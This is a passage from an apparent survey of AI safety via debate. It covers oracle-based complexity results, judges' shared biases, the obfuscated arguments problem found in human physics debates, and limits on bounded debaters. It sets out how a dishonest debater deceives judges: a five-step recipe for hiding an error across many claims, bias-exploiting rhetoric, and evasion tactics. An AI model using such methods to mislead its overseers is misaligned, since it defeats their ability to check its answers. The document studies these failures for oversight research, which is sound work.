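The proofs so far treat the judge as a known algorithm, but nobody has an algorithm for human judgement. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) therefore divides the work between a program and an oracle. The program represents a plan or a set of instructions in ordinary language, and it queries the oracle whenever it needs human judgement. For example, a program for sorting job applications might specify how to combine the oracle's answers to questions such as "Is this applicant suitable?"

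Only a theorem that relativises is sure to still hold when such an oracle is added. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) report in *How to Avoid Debate* that the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute considers a result about interactive proofs relevant to AI safety only if it relativises.

This requirement matters because IP = PSPACE seems to make the second debater unnecessary, since a single untrusted prover is enough. The proof turns logic into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). These formulas match logic on 0 and 1, but they also work for other numbers. For example, "3 and 5" equals 15. The judge tests the prover's claims at random numbers, much as Arthur tested Merlin's formula.

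Suppose part of the formula is a person's verdict on a job application that is encoded as a string of 0s and 1s. The person can judge any real application, but the test may call for a verdict on an "application" encoded as 3, 5, 12 and so on, which corresponds to no real application. Any answer the person made up would be very unlikely to fit with the rest.

A cleverer proof would not help, because the theorem is false for some oracles, and for an oracle that answers at random it is false with probability one. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible applications, and a prover convinces a judge, correctly, that the number of suitable ones is even. The judge has had time to ask the person about only a few of them. If the person's verdict were reversed on one application that the judge is unlikely to ask about, the number would be odd, but a prover who behaved exactly as before would almost certainly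 convince the judge again. When the result depends on every verdict being right, the judge has to check them all. Chen and colleagues give a similar intuition for Barbara, Chiesa and Guan's theorem that no single-prover method relativises for all computations.

With Bob as a second debater, the judge has to ask the person about only one application. The debaters can repeat the prime-counting debate with applications in place of numbers, and one application remains after 100 rounds. This argument doesn't depend on how the person reaches a verdict, so it relativises, and so does the PSPACE theorem.

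The theorems about several cooperating provers use the same kind of arithmetic and fail for the same reason. In each case, competing debaters can restore the full class:

| Class | With a fully known algorithm | With any oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing debaters |
| NEXP | Two cooperating provers who cannot communicate | Two competing debaters who can cross-examine each other |
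| RE | Two cooperating provers who share entangled quantum particles | Two competing debaters with pointers to texts of any length |

RE is larger than Hubinger's R. It contains every problem for which a computation can eventually confirm a "yes" answer, such as whether a given program ever halts. The protocol in that row needs unlimited storage, so no real system could use it.

Debate assumes that a liar's opponent can find the lie and has a reason to point it out. The single-prover theorem doesn't need this assumption, because it protects the judge even if the only prover lies. Chen and colleagues doubt that real debaters will have equal abilities or that one of them will be truthful, and they study special cases where a single prover is enough.

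### How many bits the judge has to read

Human judgement is expensive, so it matters how much of a debate the judge has to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that a few dozen bits can be enough, using a measure they call debate query complexity (DQC). For a yes-or-no question *f* about an *n*-bit input, DQC(*f*) is the smallest number of bits, counting both the input and the debate, that a judge can read and still always reach the right answer, provided that the honest debater plays optimally. The judge can use the bits already read to choose the next one, and the debate can be any length.

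The theorem states that

PSPACE/poly = {*f* : DQC(*f*) ≤ O(log *n*)},

where O(log *n*) means at most some fixed multiple of log *n*. The proof that every PSPACE/poly question needs so few bits is the method described earlier, in which the judge checks one step of its own calculation. If the calculation has *m* steps, the judge reads log₂ *m* + 3 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this cross-examination too, but it involves no saved copies, since the calculation is short enough for Alice to write down in full.

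For the converse, suppose the judge reads only ℓ bits. Each bit is 0 or 1, so it can send the judge to one of two places next. Over all possible debates, the judge can therefore visit fewer than 2^ℓ places. If ℓ is *a* log₂ *n*, that is fewer than *nᵃ* places, which is a polynomial number. Two things follow:

- The debaters can skip every round that the judge never looks at. An honest debater whose later moves depend on a skipped round can imagine any reply to it and carry on from there. This leaves a debate of polynomial length.
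- A table of polynomial size can hold the judge's entire method, listing where to look next after each possible sequence of bits. The table depends only on the length of the input, so it can serve as the hint that PSPACE/poly allows.

The result is an ordinary debate of polynomial length with a polynomial-time judge and a hint, which can decide only questions in PSPACE/poly.

The same counting explains the minimum of 20 bits for a million-bit input. If the answer depends on every input bit, the judge's table must include all *n* of them, so 2^ℓ must be at least *n*. Since 2¹⁹ is only 524,288, ℓ must be at least 20. A judge who picks bits at random and accepts an error rate of one third would still need at least 17 bits.

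Proving that a particular question needs many more bits than this would be hard. If some problem in NP required log₂ *n* + 6 bits, or about 26 for a million-bit input, any circuit solving it would need at least 8*n* gates. The best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for a problem in NP is about 5*n*, so proving that requirement would be a breakthrough in complexity theory.

These counts measure how much the judge reads, but a person might need an hour to judge a question whose answer is a single bit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how questions about human values would change the total. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) counts queries to the human oracle separately and uses cross-examination to keep their number fixed, however long the computation is.

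### Judges who make the same mistakes

If a verdict rests on a single human answer, a mistake in that answer can make the verdict wrong. Random mistakes are easy to reduce by asking several people and taking the majority answer. If each person independently answers a question correctly 80% of the time, a majority of five people is right 94% of the time. But if a question misleads most people, so that each is right only 20% of the time, the majority is right only 6% of the time, and asking more people lowers that further.

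Some evidence suggests that debaters can produce such errors deliberately. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI-written debates about detective stories, in which one debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had an AI system rewrite one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for example by making them longer, adding jargon or using fallacies. Verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers rewrote the side accusing the culprit as often as the other, so the shift came from the rhetoric and not from the rewritten side being right more often.

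The study was too small to establish an effect for any one of the four biases it tested. It probably overstates the effect of rhetoric in general, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. But training would apply a similar filter, because it rewards whatever wins. Liu and colleagues left out confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, because it is hard to trigger through text alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, treat it as a challenge for supervision methods of this kind.

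In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes a rule change that would protect against some of these errors. The proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of the questions and replace the human answers to them with any answers he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives every such replacement.

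Suppose ε is 1%, so Bob can choose 1% of questions and reverse the human answers to them. If Alice's case depends on a single human answer, Bob will reverse that one. To win, she needs a case that holds whichever 1% he chooses. Such a case also holds despite the errors people actually make, because those errors affect at most 1% of questions.

The assumption that human judges are wrong on 1% of questions depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally face, while trained debaters could send them only strange questions from within that 1%. The judges would then be wrong every time, even though the assumption about normal questions was true. Developers can observe which questions the debaters send, but they may not know the distribution of questions people normally face. The 1% remains an assumption for either set of questions.

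Bob also cannot write down his set of questions, which may be exponentially large. Irving solves this with a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff. The judge asks Cliff whether a question is in the set. Cliff returns to his saved state after each answer, so he cannot adapt to the debate. The judge also tests Cliff on a random sample of questions. If ε is 1%, Cliff should reject at most about ten in a thousand.

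Cliff has to work out a great deal before the debate begins. Irving suggests building him up gradually as the debate proceeds, but does not know how, because different branches of the argument can rely on the same human answers. It is also unclear how much of the guarantee would still hold if the debaters had limited computing power.

In the comments on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε when many questions have no known right answer to check people's answers against. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes supply better answers for comparison. Failing that, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. This would set ε near the highest value that still allows useful work, regardless of people's true error rate.

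Dai's other objection is that Bob may be too strong. Suppose the oracle can report whether any given program halts, and the debate is about one particular program. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers are relevant to that program. If Bob can choose which answers to replace after hearing the question, he can replace all the relevant ones, and Alice loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle. Alice could lose a debate about a narrow subject in the same way with human judges.

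All of this assumes that each question has a right answer. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that experts still disagree on some questions of judgement, however finely a protocol divides the task. Their example is how relevant an experiment is to whether the next AI system is scheming (secretly pursuing its own goal). Dividing the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how far this holds for AI safety research.

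Combining the parts can require judgement too. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a system is not scheming. Suppose the odds of scheming start at even and each paper halves them. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If they all rest on the same doubtful assumption and together count as only one paper, it is 33%. Every paper's own findings may be correct. Bob would then have to dispute how Alice combined them, and the judge would have to decide how much the papers depend on one another.

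## How an argument can be wrong without anyone finding the error

The proofs so far assume that when Alice's argument is false, Bob knows which part of it to dispute. The researchers who ran the physics debates at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020 wanted to see whether this happens in practice. They changed the rules each time they found a way for a dishonest debater to win, but one tactic kept working after every change. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (December 2020) reports that a debater can often build an argument for a false answer in which both sides know there is an error but neither can find it. It calls this the obfuscated arguments problem.

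### Physics puzzles and lay judges

The experiments needed questions that the debaters understood and the judge did not, so Barnes and colleagues took them from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation but confuse most people. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and the ice melts into almost exactly that weight.) One debater defended the right answer and had to be honest, while the other defended a wrong answer and could mislead the judge in any way the rules allowed.

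The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate. They set the target this high because they wanted honesty to have a clear advantage, and because a large advantage was quicker to measure than a small statistical difference.

The researchers also avoided questions that the debaters could answer only from observation. One question about a slinky caused trouble because videos showed what the spring did, but none of the researchers could find a convincing explanation. Some other puzzles turned out to have a reasonable second answer. To keep debates from becoming arguments about wording, a separate person with no special knowledge of physics ruled on what the question meant, without seeing the debate.

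Good judges were hard to find. Recruits from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, tended to rush. Those from Positly, a similar service, also judged badly, partly because they were inattentive or reasoned poorly. Barnes and Christiano then required judges to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected careful people who would still find the puzzles hard. The debaters needed training. In August 2020, *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* offered $30 an hour to people who would train as honest debaters, ideally for at least five hours a week over two months or more. It also asked for volunteers to try to break the rules.

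The work was exploratory. In an interview with the podcaster Filan (2021), Barnes said that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for it, and described watching people play strategically and then changing the rules to favour honesty. The published evidence consists of the tactics that worked and examples of the arguments. It includes no overall win rate, so it is unclear how often judges chose correctly under any version of the rules, or how close they came to 90%.

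### The rules added against each tactic

In the first debates, the two debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. These debates did not work reliably, even when able and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could avoid the weak part of the argument. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question.

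Barnes and colleagues therefore divided the debate into rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote an argument of two to four short claims, then objected to parts of the other's argument. The next round covered a single disputed objection. Whoever won the last round won the debate. The researchers told judges that exactly one debater was honest, so they would look for evidence of a lie instead of weighing one case against the other.

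The debaters wrote their arguments at the same time because whoever framed the puzzle first seemed to have an advantage. A dishonest debater could break the problem down in an unhelpful way and then make claims that were all true but suggested the wrong answer. In the ice-cube puzzle, for example, Alice could say that the bubble takes up space below the waterline and that the air escapes when the ice melts. These claims do not show that the water level falls, but both are true, so Bob has no error to point out if he can only dispute individual claims. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round, asking which answer was better given the claims, so that Bob could dispute the step from the claims to the conclusion.

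Judges decided which of two answers was better, not whether a statement was true, because the truth of some statements is unclear. For example, France has no king, so it is unclear whether "The King of France is bald" is false or neither true nor false. Cross-examination was used to deal with ambiguous wording.

Another tactic was to keep returning to the same question. At one stage, a random draw decided which debater chose the subject of the next round. A dishonest debater could choose the same question whenever they won the draw, so that the debate never reached a claim the judge could check. A new rule deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next subject. If only one debater was willing to lose the points, that debater chose. If both were, a random draw decided between them, and if neither was, the debate ended.

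Debaters who state probabilities needed their own scoring rule. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and Bob says 98% while Alice says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to the correct outcome, Alice wins 98% of the time, so training would teach debaters to be overconfident. Barnes and Christiano instead used a proper scoring rule, under which debaters do best on average by stating the probabilities they actually believe. For example, a debater's score could be the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct outcome. Alice then beats Bob by about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses by about 5.3 when it is false. Bob scores higher on average, because 2% of 5.3 is more than 98% of 0.02. Training would have to maximise a debater's expected score rather than its chance of winning.

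The last rule dealt with claims that depend on each other. Suppose Alice supports a false answer with two claims, and Bob knows only that they cannot both be true. If he gives each a 50% chance, he seems to accept a 25% chance that both are true. The rule therefore had debaters judge each claim assuming that Alice had answered her earlier questions correctly. Bob could then give the first claim 50% and the second 0%.

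### A mistake that Barnes could not find

An early case of the tactic that survived came up in 2019, when Barnes played both sides of a debate about whether two pipes would squirt water equally far. Barnes believed that without friction they had to, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The opposing argument used Bernoulli's principle, by which the pressure in a fluid is lower where the fluid flows faster. This seemed to mean that one pipe had higher pressure and so would squirt farther. Friction could not explain the difference, because Bernoulli's principle also assumes that no energy is lost. Barnes was fairly sure that the opposing argument contained a mistake but could not find it.

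Bob could try to win the debate by explaining the point about perpetual motion. The judge would have to decide which of two large arguments was stronger overall, and Barnes and colleagues doubted this would work in subjects the judge does not understand. To narrow the debate to one small claim, Bob has to say which step about the pipes is wrong. If he can't, Alice's argument counts as correct under the rules.

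Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that debate might fail when optimal play takes more computation than the debaters can do. Barnes and Christiano added the observation that people can often create this situation deliberately, in ordinary language. They give roughly the following recipe:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
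3. Check that the subclaim would help to support your answer if people accepted it, and that an honest debater might plausibly say it.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Repeat the process for the claims you now have to defend.

In the pipes argument, for example, the claim "The pressure is higher in this pipe" is relevant, sounds like something an honest physicist would say, and would support the answer if it were true.

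The subclaim has a 50% chance of being true so that Bob can only guess which part of the argument to dispute. If the chance were only 10%, he would dispute the subclaim and usually be right, and if it were 90%, he would dispute the step from the subclaim to the answer. Alice does not need to know which part is false, and it is better for her not to, because if the debaters are copies of one AI system, Bob probably knows whatever she does.

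After enough repetitions, Alice may end up defending a claim that happens to be true. If not, the debate has produced many false claims that she can now assume, which make it easy to defend another false claim.

### One false claim in 1,024

A version in formal logic shows exactly how the error gets lost. The notation A ⇒ F means "if A, then F", which logicians count as false only when A is true and F is false. Let F be a false statement that Alice has to defend, such as "seven is an even number". Let A be "the first coin landed heads", where neither debater has seen the coin. Alice makes two claims:

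- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

If both claims were true, F would follow. Since F is false, exactly one of them must be false. Claim 2 is false if the coin landed heads, and claim 1 is false if it landed tails. Bob knows this but has not seen the coin, so he doesn't know which claim to dispute.

Alice then defends each claim with two more. She uses two new coins that neither debater has seen, and lets B and C be the statements that they landed heads:

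- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Claims 1.1 and 1.2 together imply claim 1, and claims 2.1 and 2.2 together imply claim 2. Whatever the coins show, only one of the four is false:

| First coin (A) | Coin that matters | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Tails | B is heads | 1.1 |
| Tails | B is tails | 1.2 |
| Heads | C is heads | 2.1 |
| Heads | C is tails | 2.2 |

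Each row has a probability of one quarter. Alice can continue in the same way for as long as she likes. To defend any claim P, she takes a new coin, lets D be the statement that it landed heads, and claims D ⇒ P and (D ⇒ P) ⇒ P. If P is true, both claims are true, because an "if … then" statement with a true conclusion is always true. If P is false and the coin landed heads, D ⇒ P is false and (D ⇒ P) ⇒ P is true. If P is false and the coin landed tails, D ⇒ P is true and (D ⇒ P) ⇒ P is false, because its condition is true and its conclusion is false. So a true claim always splits into two true claims, and a false claim always splits into one true claim and one false one.

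Alice's more complicated claims avoid adding a second error for Bob to find. She could have defended claim 1 more simply, with "B" and "B ⇒ A", but if A were true and B false, she would be using a false claim to support a true one.

Each level doubles the number of claims, but only one claim at each level is false. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims at the bottom, called leaves, and any given leaf is 99.9% likely to be true. To reach the false one, Bob has to guess correctly between two claims at each of the ten levels. With twenty levels, his chance of reaching it is less than one in a million.

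The debate about the primes up to 16 also had a single false leaf, but Bob found it because he knew the true count in every range. Barnes and colleagues describe a counting debate in which he doesn't know these counts. Suppose Alice and Bob are counting the items in 1,024 blocks. They know the exact total and can count any single block exactly, but can only estimate the number in larger groups. Alice claims a total that is 8 too high. Whenever she splits a group in two, she adjusts both estimates equally so that they add up to her claim. Bob cannot tell which half is wrong and has to guess. If the surplus ends up as one extra item in each of 8 blocks, he has a 1 in 128 chance of reaching one of them. An obfuscated argument works best when it contains just enough error to make the conclusion false, because a larger error is easier to find. If Alice's total were 1,024 too high, there could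 be an error in every block.

### Proving that a number has factors without finding them

The coins make the argument easy to analyse, but nobody would be fooled by it. Barnes and Christiano also give an example from number theory. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that a security company published as a factoring challenge. Bob says, correctly, that it is composite (a product of smaller numbers). Alice says it is prime.

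Bob can prove his answer without knowing a single factor. For example, he can use Fermat's little theorem, which states that dividing 2^(*N* − 1) by an odd prime *N* leaves a remainder of 1. For 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 is composite, but the calculation does not reveal that 91 is 7 × 13. For a 617-digit number, the calculation takes about 2,000 squarings, which a computer can do almost instantly. Bob's argument consists of the result of a test like this and a proof that the test is reliable.

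Alice picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none from *X* up to its square root. She can stop at the square root because every composite number has a prime factor in that range. For 91, she could claim that there are no factors from 2 to 5 and none from 6 to 9. The second claim is false because 7 divides 91. For RSA-2048, the square root has 309 digits, and she chooses *X* so that the factor she denies seems equally likely to be on either side.

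If Bob could always tell which of Alice's claims was false, he could factor RSA-2048. He would dispute the false claim, she would split its range in two, and he would again know which half was wrong. After about 1,000 rounds, only one number would be left, and it would be a factor. So if Bob cannot factor RSA-2048, he cannot reliably choose the right claim to dispute. He can only say that one of her claims must be wrong because his own proof is right. Alice can likewise say that his proof must contain a mistake, although she can't find it.

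This example depends on factoring being hard, and people have recently factored larger numbers than before. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors of a 270-digit challenge number, found with the AI model Claude on 19 September. This factorization was the second record in 16 days, but *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) explains that RSA-2048 remains out of reach for ordinary computers.

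In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. Two days earlier, the Financial Times had reported that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the encryption standard that uses numbers of this size. According to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the newspaper's sources were two people familiar with the matter, and a senior official at Britain's cybersecurity agency said the research concerned other algorithms in use. As of December 2026, there is therefore no publicly known way to factor RSA-2048, so Alice's argument still works against a debater limited to public methods.

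The argument no longer works for the 270-digit number. Until September, Alice could have argued that this number was prime, and Bob could only have guessed which half of the range to dispute. Now he can look up the smaller factor, which has 135 digits and begins with 6366, and he will choose the right half every time. Whether an argument is obfuscated depends on what the debaters can work out. A more capable Bob can find the error in some arguments where a weaker Bob could not, but a more capable Alice can also look for harder problems to hide her errors in.

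### What the judge sees

Barnes and Christiano do not expect the factoring example to defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments look very different. Bob may be able to convince the judge that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a 617-digit number. Alice should then have found any mistake in the proof, so her failure to find one is evidence that the proof is sound, whereas Bob's failure to find a factor is not evidence that Alice's argument is sound. The judge could refuse to accept arguments like Alice's. A commenter on the post asked why the judge could not check every step of Bob's argument. This seems feasible for a test as simple as Fermat's, since the theorem's proof takes less than a page and a computer can do the calculation.

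The difficult case is one where the honest argument is also long. Suppose Alice is honest and her answer is right. She presents a long argument that any one of many possible mistakes would invalidate, and Bob says there is probably a mistake somewhere, but he doesn't know where. If Alice is instead dishonest and has built an obfuscated argument, Bob says the same thing. The steps the judge checks are all correct in the honest case and almost all correct in the dishonest one.

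Checking a random sample of steps hardly helps. Suppose the judge thinks a 1,024-step argument is equally likely to be entirely correct or to have one false step, and checks 100 steps at random. If there is a false step, the judge has a 90% chance of missing it. If all 100 are correct, the judge should raise the probability that the argument is sound from 50% to only about 53%. Accepting every argument in which nobody can find a mistake would mean siding with dishonest debaters, but rejecting all such arguments would mean rejecting honest debaters too.

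The judge could resolve this dilemma by knowing whether Bob would have found a mistake if one existed. An honest Alice cannot always show that he would have. Bob might be unable to find it, or she might not know whether he could. She might also know that he could, but only from having seen many similar cases, which she cannot show the judge in a debate.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build a flawed argument indistinguishable from a correct one for every physics question they were studying. They published examples for three puzzles, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaw in any of these arguments except by going through every claim. In the early rounds, it was unclear which half of the argument the mistake was in. One commenter noticed that in the ball puzzle, the honest debater had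 doubted each part equally, like someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

For comparison, they published parts of two honest arguments. One already had around 30 claims with less than half of it written out. The largest disagreement about any of its final claims was between probabilities of almost 100% and 96%. If 30 independent claims each have a 96% chance of being true, there is only a 29% chance that all of them are. A dishonest debater can therefore reject the conclusion while accepting that each claim is very probably true.

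The judge then has to decide whether a claim deserves near-certainty or only 96% confidence. Barnes and Christiano found that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to ask. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, if the honest debater says 99.9% and the dishonest one says 96%, the judge should favour the honest debater only when at least 98.9% sure that the claim is true. A layperson who has just read a few sentences about buoyancy will rarely be that sure of any claim in them.

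The other honest argument, about a puzzle called "Three bergs", had more than 20 claims and had reached a final claim in only one branch. Debaters could quote Wikipedia to support their claims, but the honest debater had not thought hard enough about which quotations would be available for one claim. If the judge had ruled on that claim, the honest side would probably have lost despite having the right answer. To repair the argument, the honest debater would have had to rebuild part of it around all the forces on the iceberg, including its slight buoyancy in air. Even an honest expert may need several attempts to write an argument that holds up at every point.

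Barnes and Christiano considered two features that might distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. First, an obfuscated argument does not match the reasoning that led the debater to the answer. But an honest physicist may also have reached the answer by intuition or a shortcut, and would have to replace it with steps a layperson can check. Second, an obfuscated argument is long and fails if any of many steps is wrong, but honest arguments can be like that too. Even in mathematics, people have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

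The evidence that nobody can tell the two kinds of argument apart comes mainly from the researchers' own attempts. When a commenter asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, the answer was "Not systematically", with the caveat that people may not be naturally good at this strategy, so AI systems could use it more effectively than human debates suggest. The strategy also worked in debates without formal rounds, but it was less clear how much it helped there because a dishonest debater already had easier options, such as changing the subject.

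Amplification has a similar problem. A person could break a question into subquestions that the AI system cannot answer reliably. The combined answer would then be wrong, and it might be impossible to tell these subquestions from a good set without working through all of them.

The same commenter suggested letting Bob start a new debate about whether Alice's argument was obfuscated. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but that Bob probably can't always make his case. For example, an experienced physicist may sense that one approach to a problem will get messy and another will stay clean, and this intuition may reliably indicate which argument is honest. But it comes from having solved many problems, and Bob cannot break it down into steps for the judge to check.

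## What debaters with limited computation can establish

In the midpoint debate, Bob has to know which half of a false claim to dispute, and only his unlimited computing power guarantees that he does. If the program has 1,000 bits of memory, the obvious way to test Alice's midpoint is to run the program for up to 2⁹⁹⁹ steps. Alice needs almost no computation to lie, because any wrong string of 1,000 bits can serve as a false snapshot.

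*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) also points out that finding a flawed subclaim can take far more computation than writing the subclaims. This doesn't matter for debaters who can solve every PSPACE problem, but it is a serious obstacle for real ones.

Barnes told Filan that unlimited computing power for debaters was "a totally unreasonable assumption", and nobody working on debate expected to build debaters that had it. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that trained systems would have concepts compact enough to let them solve problems whose human-readable arguments are exponentially long. The debaters could then spell out only the disputed parts for the judge. By December 2020 they thought this was too optimistic.

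### How recursion loses its advantage

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes the failure using two oracles. One stands for human judgement and the other for what an AI system has learned. The AI oracle can answer more questions, but it sometimes returns "I don't know". A person can check one of its answers by breaking it into many smaller questions for the human oracle.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that only the AI oracle can judge, and justifying each one takes 1,000 steps that a human can check. The full human-readable argument then has a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice writes down her 1,000 steps, Bob picks one, she expands it into 1,000 smaller steps, and Bob picks one of those for the judge to check. Alice writes only 2,000 steps in total. With *d* levels, she would write 1,000 × *d* steps instead of 1,000*ᵈ*.

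This works if the AI oracle can tell Bob which of Alice's steps is wrong. But if it returns "I don't know" for all 1,000, Alice can give 1,000 answers with exactly one wrong, without knowing which one herself. Bob then has to expand every step to find the error, which again takes a million steps.

### From PSPACE to MA

Barnes and Christiano conclude that when the honest debater has limited computing power, people can trust essentially only the conclusions verifiable with that much power. If the debaters run in polynomial time, those are the conclusions in MA, the class of problems where a prover (Merlin) writes a proof and a verifier (Arthur) checks it using random numbers.

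Debate can reach MA because, if an argument has polynomial length, Alice can write out all of it and Bob can check every step. Barnes and Christiano point out that a developer with enough computation for this could skip the complicated debate rules, have both debaters write out their full arguments, and use a model trained to imitate a human checker to check them.

Debate between polynomial-time debaters can settle only questions that Arthur could settle with one written proof from Merlin and a polynomial amount of checking. Suppose some debate protocol works for such debaters, and Bob has one honest method that beats every dishonest Alice. Both debaters are then programs that finish in polynomial time, so Merlin can write down Alice's program as his proof. Arthur runs it against Bob's program and sees who wins. If the answer is right, Merlin can supply an honest Alice, who wins. If it is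 wrong, Bob's program beats any program Merlin supplies.

Barnes told Filan about a related idea. If Bob has no idea where the error is, his choices are no better than random ones, so a random number generator could replace him. This equivalence is fairly clear when a single false step ruins the argument, but less clear when the argument contains alternatives, because it may then still hold despite a false step. Barnes said that the formal proofs had become "a bit of a headache" and were unfinished.

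Complexity theorists conjecture that MA equals NP, so in terms of complexity classes, two bounded debaters may establish no more than a single AI system that writes a checkable proof. Debate could still save the judge work, since the debaters might verify an argument too long for any person to read. Barnes and Christiano expect that such an argument would have to be small compared with the computation used in training.

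They think being limited to MA caused serious problems in their experiments with people, though they acknowledge that this might sound like an academic complaint. An expert can often be justified in having 90% confidence in an answer, but can much less often write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that establishes that confidence through steps a layperson can verify. The expert's concepts make the reasoning short, and the expert may trust those concepts from experience rather than from any argument based on simpler principles.

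### Which arguments survive random checking

If Bob cannot tell where an error is, he can still check the argument's leaves at random. If *k* of the *N* leaves are false, each check finds an error with probability *k*/*N*, so Bob needs *N*/*k* checks on average to find one. For a 95% chance, he needs about three times as many.

Finding the one error in an obfuscated argument with 1,024 leaves therefore takes about 1,000 checks, which is no better than checking every leaf. With a million leaves and one error, it takes about a million. But if a million-leaf argument could only be wrong when at least 100,000 leaves were false, ten checks would be enough on average to find a false one. So Barnes and Christiano trust arguments that are either small enough to search for a single flaw or robust enough to be correct unless they contain many flaws.

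In a social science example from Li and colleagues, an AI system says a statistical assumption is sound because most published papers on the subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says 66 of them support the assumption. If the majority is really against it, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob picks papers at random from her 66 and has about a one in four chance of exposing her each time. If she had said 50 papers support the assumption, a single false entry could have changed the result, and Bob would have to check all 50.

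| The conclusion holds if | Alice says | Fewest false entries if she is wrong | Average random checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most papers support it | 99 of 99 do | 50 | 2 |
| Most papers support it | 66 of 99 do | 17 | 4 |
| Most papers support it | 50 of 99 do | 1 | 50 |
| All papers support it | 99 of 99 do | 1 | 99 |

The physics arguments were mostly like the last row, because each conclusion needed every step to be true.

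When each entry needs its own argument, the number of debates Bob needs to find a false leaf multiplies with each level. If he has a one in four chance of picking a false claim at each of five levels, he reaches a false leaf once in 4⁵, or 1,024, debates. If every claim in the tree had to be true, he might need about 9.5 billion debates, because a tree with 99 branches at each of five levels has about that many leaves.

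Li and colleagues proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can improve on this kind of count by more than a constant factor when every leaf contains a different question. The bound holds even if Bob is honest, helps the judge and can see the whole argument. A better protocol would have to use some knowledge of how human judgement works. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument small enough or robust enough to check at random.

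### Proposed ways out

The simplest response is for Bob to tell the judge that Alice's argument looks suspicious. One of the researchers pointed out in a comment below their post that an obfuscated argument only has to look normal to the judge, not to the expert, and that Bob may be unable to explain what bothers him. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics, a judge who knew some physics might notice that Alice had avoided a simpler argument about energy. In a debate about quantum physics, Barnes would have had no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. So judges can recognise suspicious arguments mainly in subjects they already understand, where they need the least help.

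A judge may still be able to learn to recognise signs of obfuscation. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* noted that Alice has to spread the probability of error over many leaves. This is easy with prime factors, but people might know it to be hard in other subjects, because a lie may soon lead to a contradiction. The reply was that weaker forms of obfuscation are probably common. If someone asks for the best product, Alice can offer the best she has found so far while knowing that a longer search might turn up a better one. In most such cases, Bob can win if he gets more computing time than she had. Extra time doesn't help much with factoring, where a debater knows almost nothing until it finds a factor. To rule out obfuscation, researchers would have to show that such sharp gaps occur only in problems with extra structure that Bob can exploit.

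In a second debate about whether errors in Alice's argument could be found, Bob often couldn't explain his reasons. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that he could test her instead. In the factoring example, he multiplies two primes he chose and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. Only Bob knows the answer. If the copy gets it wrong, the debate can continue on Bob's question, where he can prove her wrong. If the copy gets it right, he has to dispute a step of her original argument.

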